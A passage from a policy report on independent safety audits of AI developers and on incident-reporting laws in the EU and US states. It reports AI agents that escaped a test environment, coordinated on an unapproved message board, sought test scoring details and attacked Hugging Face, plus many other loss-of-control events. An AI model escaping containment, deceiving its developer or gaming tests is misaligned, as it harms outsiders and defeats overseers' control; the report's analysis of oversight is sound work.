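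Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said he was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on ..." (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Talks between Apollo and OpenAI had not finished by 5 December.

Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI's announcement divides Apollo's work into two stages, so if OpenAI meant to begin with a small piece of one model's training and widen access later, Chen and Meinke could be describing the same offer. But Meinke wrote about the full scope. The announcement also promised selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems for the first stage alone, which is hard to fit into one part of one model's training.

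Apollo needs broad access to judge the claims in its remit. One of the four claims is that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls. If Apollo examined a single stage of one model's training, it could honestly report finding nothing wrong, but the claim would still be almost untested because a model could learn subversion at another stage. Another claim is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, which nobody can check without records of that use. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, likewise called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

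Still, the dispute is a mildly encouraging sign of assessors' independence. Apollo complained in public before it had published any findings, while it was still negotiating with the company it was criticising. The terms of OpenAI's 2025 contracts were themselves confidential. However, Chen treated the complaint as an improper way to apply pressure, and assessors hoping for a second contract will have noticed his tone.

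### The September promise

Much of the disappointment with OpenAI's programme comes from a 12 September post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, quotes him calling employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea". NPR and Mowshowitz both take this as a pledge that OpenAI would offer the same, though it could also be read as a compliment to Anthropic, which had just promised such access.

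If so, OpenAI hasn't kept the pledge yet. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. An auditor who can't read those messages learns what is in the company's official record, but not which engineer objected at the time. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed employees, thinks the post was "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to drop quietly. He has an obvious grievance, but the published terms support his view.

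OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work, says assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both statements can be true. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which Transluce will use to document its terms, sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations in general, rather than for embedded ones specifically. A company might also sensibly hesitate to open its Slack to four organisations at once. But Anthropic had given one organisation much wider access a month earlier, and OpenAI could have started the same way.

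Mowshowitz's assessment seems about right. He is glad that credible groups are doing valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow, but says it falls short of what Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning the September post, which makes a retreat look more likely.

### Which terms matter most

Payment is probably the term that matters least to an assessor's independence, although it is the one people usually ask about. Transluce takes no money from developers. OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors in 2025, never on condition of a particular result, and some declined. But an assessor that takes no money can still depend on a developer for access. Apollo and METR build their reputations on having seen what others can't, so losing access would hurt them more than losing a fee.

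The developer's power to set the scope matters most, because assessors can't find problems in what they aren't shown. When a developer redacts something, the assessor has at least seen it and can object. But if OpenAI shows Apollo only one stage of training, Apollo can't know what it missed in the others. METR's agreement with OpenAI handles the scope problem fairly well. It covers the largest reinforcement learning run, which is harder for OpenAI to manipulate than a choice of "selected" models, and METR sets its own priorities within that run.

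Both companies have more control over redactions than their assessors do, and neither arrangement gives an outsider the final decision. Apollo's terms rule out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. This is a good rule but easy to get around, because the terms allow OpenAI to redact the evidence behind a conclusion. Readers could then see an alarming conclusion without any support for it, and OpenAI could say that the assessor hadn't proved its case. An arbitrator trusted by both sides, with access to the full text, would improve the process at little expense.

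The right to talk about refusals is the best safeguard the assessors have, since it lets others see when a developer abuses the other terms. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency". They place almost no burden on a developer that behaves well, and they reveal no secrets unless the refusal itself would give one away. But if OpenAI declines ten requests and Transluce says so, the disclosure will only have an effect if customers and legislators care.

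### A finding that the developer opposed

None of this shows whether an assessor would publish a finding that seriously hurt the developer, or whether the developer would allow it. The nearest example so far is a finding that a company would rather not see published, that Anthropic may have crossed its own early warning threshold without recognizing it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

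It was a mild test, however, because METR accepted the most important conclusion and there is no sign that Anthropic tried to stop METR. When a developer doesn't object, outsiders can't tell whether the contract or the developer's goodwill protected the assessor.

A harder test would be a report, published over the developer's objections, that the developer's central safety claim is wrong, with enough evidence for other experts to judge. The developer's response would be just as informative. If it invited the same assessors back on the same terms, that would be very good evidence that assessors can be independent on negotiated terms. If it replaced them with more lenient ones, the next assessors would conclude that criticism could lose them the work. A run of favourable reports would show little about independence, because safe models and timid assessors would both produce one.

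The Apollo and Transluce reports, which should appear in 2027, will offer a weaker test before then. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will have Transluce's full findings and could say publicly whether the redacted version represents them fairly. If it declined to say, readers should assume that some of the redacted material mattered.

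## When disclosure should begin, and how incidents are reported

Transluce can examine a model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report will leave that model out. Most publication laws have a similar gap because they don't require a developer to publish its test results until the day it releases a model. By then, its staff may have spent months using the model to write code and run experiments. If something goes wrong during those months, it can hurt people who have never heard of the model.

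In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack is the best test so far of the rules on early disclosure, and lawyers still disagree about whether any of those rules required OpenAI to report it.

### When each duty takes effect

| Stage | Duty | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Notice to the European Commission that a model passes the threshold for systemic risk | Within two weeks of the developer knowing that it does or will |
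| Internal use | Risk summaries for California, New York and Illinois | Every three months, or on another schedule |
| Before release | Safety framework for the AI Office, under the EU's Code of Practice | Complete at least two weeks before the model goes on the EU market |
| Release | Transparency report in the three states, and California's training-data statement | By the day of release |
| Release | The EU's training-data summary and the Code's report on the model's risks | When the model goes on the EU market |
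| After release | Audit in Illinois | Every year from 2028 |
| Any stage | Published safety framework in the three states | Always, with material changes published within 30 days |
| Any stage | Incident reports | Between 24 hours and 15 days after discovery in most cases |

The EU requires the earliest disclosure, a notice to the Commission that a model will pass 10^25 operations in training. Developers can usually work this out in advance, because they have to reserve computers long before they train a large model. But the Commission learns from the notice only that a large model is coming, not what it can do. The report on the model's risks is due when the model goes on the market, and a company that keeps a model for itself may never have to write one. The AI Act's preamble says that the duties shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes, provided that these aren't essential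 to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

### Summaries of internal-use risk

The American states deal with internal use more directly. The California Legislature requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. A developer could choose to report once a year, and may have replaced the models by the time it reports on them.

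New York's rule, which starts on 1 January 2027, is slightly stricter. According to a summary by IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, a developer there can request a different schedule but needs the state's agreement. The Illinois General Assembly also mentions agreement by the state's agency, but its wording is unclear, and the agreement might apply only to the written updates.

All three states require developers to send summaries of their assessments, so a developer that hasn't made any assessments has nothing to send. California partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to cover in their frameworks how they assess internal-use risk, and to follow those frameworks. Illinois won't require frameworks until 2028. If its duty to send summaries starts in 2027, as its transparency reporting does, the state may receive very little in the first year.

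The summaries may also not reach the officials who could use them. SB 53 expressly lets the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports and employees' reports to other parts of government, but that clause doesn't mention internal-use summaries. California's attorney general, the only official who can penalise a developer under the Act, might therefore never see one. In New York, the office that receives the summaries must consider sending them to the attorney general.

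Even a brief and self-serving summary is useful as a record of what the company believed before anything went wrong. If a developer told California in June that its agents were very unlikely to escape from their test environment, and they escaped in July, officials could ask what the June assessment had missed. Without that record, officials would have to rely on the company's later account, which might be selective.

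### Disclosing how AI helps to build AI

A company's most important internal use of an AI model may be to help develop the next one. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI for this purpose. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the framework would let the federal government see more of AI's role in developing new models, as a federal task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers.

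The main argument for such a rule is that a developer's capabilities could improve very quickly between releases. Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research, which could set off an "intelligence explosion" in which each generation of models rapidly produces a better one. If that happened inside one company over a few months, a transparency report published on release day would come after the important events. A less dramatic argument is that a model that writes training code could pass its faults on to its successor, and an official who didn't know the model had written that code wouldn't know to look there for the cause.

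Developers have a serious objection to such a rule, because it would expose their most valuable methods. A good way to divide research among hundreds of agents and check their work could be worth more than any single model, because it speeds up the development of every later one. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's October study of this subject show how much a developer might want to withhold.

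The objection is strong against publishing these methods, but much weaker against telling the government in confidence how much of the work AI now does. An official could learn a lot from knowing whether agents can start a training run without a person's approval, what share of the code no human reads, and how much computing power the agents use for research. A rival couldn't copy much from this information. Some of the figures are still sensitive, because competitors could infer from a sudden jump in agents' use of computing power that a new method works, so the public could get broad ranges like those on the EU's documentation form.

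### How quickly a company must report

No federal law generally requires an American developer to report dangerous behaviour by its models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, Reuters, 2026) explains that older rules apply only if the behaviour causes certain kinds of harm. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that sees something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if there was no breach or loss.

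*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. The three state laws came later.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
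| New York | 72 hours | When it determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | 72 hours | When it has facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | When it discovers the risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |
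| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | When it becomes aware of its model's involvement | As under the Act |

The Code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

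When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so a company in California could investigate for several weeks before concluding that it had discovered a critical safety incident. That would be harder in New York or Illinois, where a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the deadline. A 72-hour deadline isn't very demanding, since the initial report needs little more than a date, a short description and a reason why the event qualifies, and the developer can amend it later.

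The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to people or property to have happened already. If a model were about to shut down a hospital's computers but hadn't yet done any harm, the rule would bind the developer only if the event fitted the fourth kind, which doesn't require harm.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk AI systems, describes incident reporting as an early warning system that helps authorities notice harmful patterns. Authorities can't see these patterns if companies report only disasters. But companies worry that a report will become evidence against them. To reassure them, the Commission's template for general-purpose models states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting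 under the EU AI Act*.

### Was the Hugging Face attack a critical safety incident?

OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on experimental models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got past the environment's controls, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's statement that the intruders accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models or datasets.

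Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 are easy to rule out on these facts. Two require death or bodily injury, caused either by access to a frontier model's weights or by loss of control of a model. The third requires harm on the Act's catastrophic scale, which is more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but nobody has reported any injuries, and five datasets are unlikely to be worth $1 billion.

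The fourth kind, a model that deceives its developer, doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. It has four elements:

1. **The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer.** Breaking through a barrier isn't necessarily deceptive, just as a burglar who forces a window hasn't tricked the owner. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. That is better evidence, particularly if they tried to hide the board.
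2. **It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.** The agents bypassed controls meant to isolate them, so this element seems to be met if the first one is.
3. **This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** OpenAI could say that it was testing the models' ability to hack and that they hacked. But the behaviour in question is deceiving the developer, and a cybersecurity test isn't normally designed to bring that out. The exception probably shouldn't apply.
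4. **The manner of it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.** Agents that can escape, organise themselves by the hundred and break into a real company might be able to do the same to an electricity supplier. On the other hand, they did limited damage and seem to have cared mainly about their test, which is some way from a billion-dollar attack.

A cautious company would have reported the attack under this clause, but another could reasonably have argued that it didn't meet the first and fourth elements. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Illinois has adopted the same definition, so its shorter deadline would have made no difference to an event like this one.

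Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of the developer's controls. The attack would have fitted those categories much more easily. But SB 1047 also required the event to demonstrably increase the risk of a disaster, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about the fourth element.

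OpenAI, too, asked California in August to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly in July and also told the EU's AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to tell the Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) is more doubtful that OpenAI had to report it.

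The AI Act's definition could support either view. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The attack might have breached data protection law if the five datasets contained personal data, and it might count as serious harm to property. It is also unclear how far the Act covers an experimental model that hasn't gone on the market. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better, and OpenAI has signed the Code.

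On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR published an investigation it had carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, notes that outside investigators had access only because OpenAI allowed it. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, but METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. A developer that relied on Hugging Face's account might protect its answer keys better but miss the actual problem.

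Other incidents came out more slowly. In early September, Reuters connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed case from May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. Also in September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on RubyGems, another recently discovered incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Bot Mutiny relays a Euronews report that an Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

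A coalition of 15 states then demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed the company at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

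OpenAI had told the European Commission about the attack, but the Commission wasn't satisfied with what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered. By November, it was still trying to find out how many other incidents there had been. According to Uuk's summary of its later questions, the Commission also asked where the EU was affected and how each company had changed its safety practices. It also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

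### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The state brought its claims under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, so it did not need to show that the attack was a critical safety incident. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

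The state's most important allegation about disclosure is that OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public had heard about roughly a third of them at most. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as OpenAI publishing only the cases that affected outsiders. But a reader of the public list couldn't have known that it was incomplete, or what OpenAI had left out.

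The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and set up a framework for disclosing further misbehaviour. It says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. No court has tested either side's claims yet.

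The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the return of any money it obtained improperly, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties for the two defendants would total $400,000. A court might count violations differently, perhaps by the number of people OpenAI misled, which could make the total far larger. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report a single event that qualifies as a critical safety incident.

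The complaint also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored obvious signs that its agents had been escaping. This allegation matters most for early disclosure, because a report on those signs could have reached officials in time to prevent the attack.

### Would earlier notice have helped?

A faster deadline for reporting the attack itself would have done little to stop it. The attack lasted about 60 hours, so a developer that noticed it immediately could have waited until it ended and still met New York's 72-hour deadline. A report can help other companies check their own systems and can preserve evidence, but when the attackers are software, it will usually come too late for the first victim.

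Reporting the earlier warnings might have done more. If OpenAI had noticed the German incident in May, and a law had required it to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers within 72 hours, officials would have heard about it more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. They could have asked how OpenAI isolated its agents, and they could have warned other developers to check for the same weakness.

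It is much less certain that this would have prevented the attack. SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services power to halt a test, and an official with little technical training might have accepted a reassuring answer. OpenAI had more information than any report would have contained, and the state alleges that the company didn't act on the warning signs. Somebody would have had to understand the warning and be able to make the company respond.

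OpenAI's prompt announcement in July is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that voluntary reporting works. Hugging Face had been attacked and could have gone public itself, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. Cases in which only the developer knows that something happened are a better test. The website hijacking did not become public for about four months, and the lawsuit suggests that there were many other incidents. One company's record in one summer can't establish how often developers stay silent, but it gives legislators a reason to cover near misses in reporting laws.

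Requiring reports of near misses could also overwhelm an office with a small staff. One developer might send eighty, most of them about an agent that briefly reached a website it shouldn't have. The law could require an immediate report when a model enters an outsider's system or escapes from an environment meant to contain it, and a quarterly list of the rest. The list would be confidential, and the internal-use summaries already provide a suitable channel for it.

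AI regulators could borrow American aviation's way of dealing with companies' and pilots' fear of punishment. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. A similar promise to AI developers would give engineers less reason to describe an escape as a minor technical fault, though it shouldn't cover harm to outsiders or a company that ignored earlier warnings.

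California may struggle to make such a change quickly. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois have given the offices that collect incident reports a broader power to recommend changes to their Acts, though the offices' first reports aren't due until 2028 and 2029.

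The Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, starting in January 2027. In 2026, one developer reportedly admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If the first summary lists no incidents for that year, the legislature will have good evidence that the definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow.
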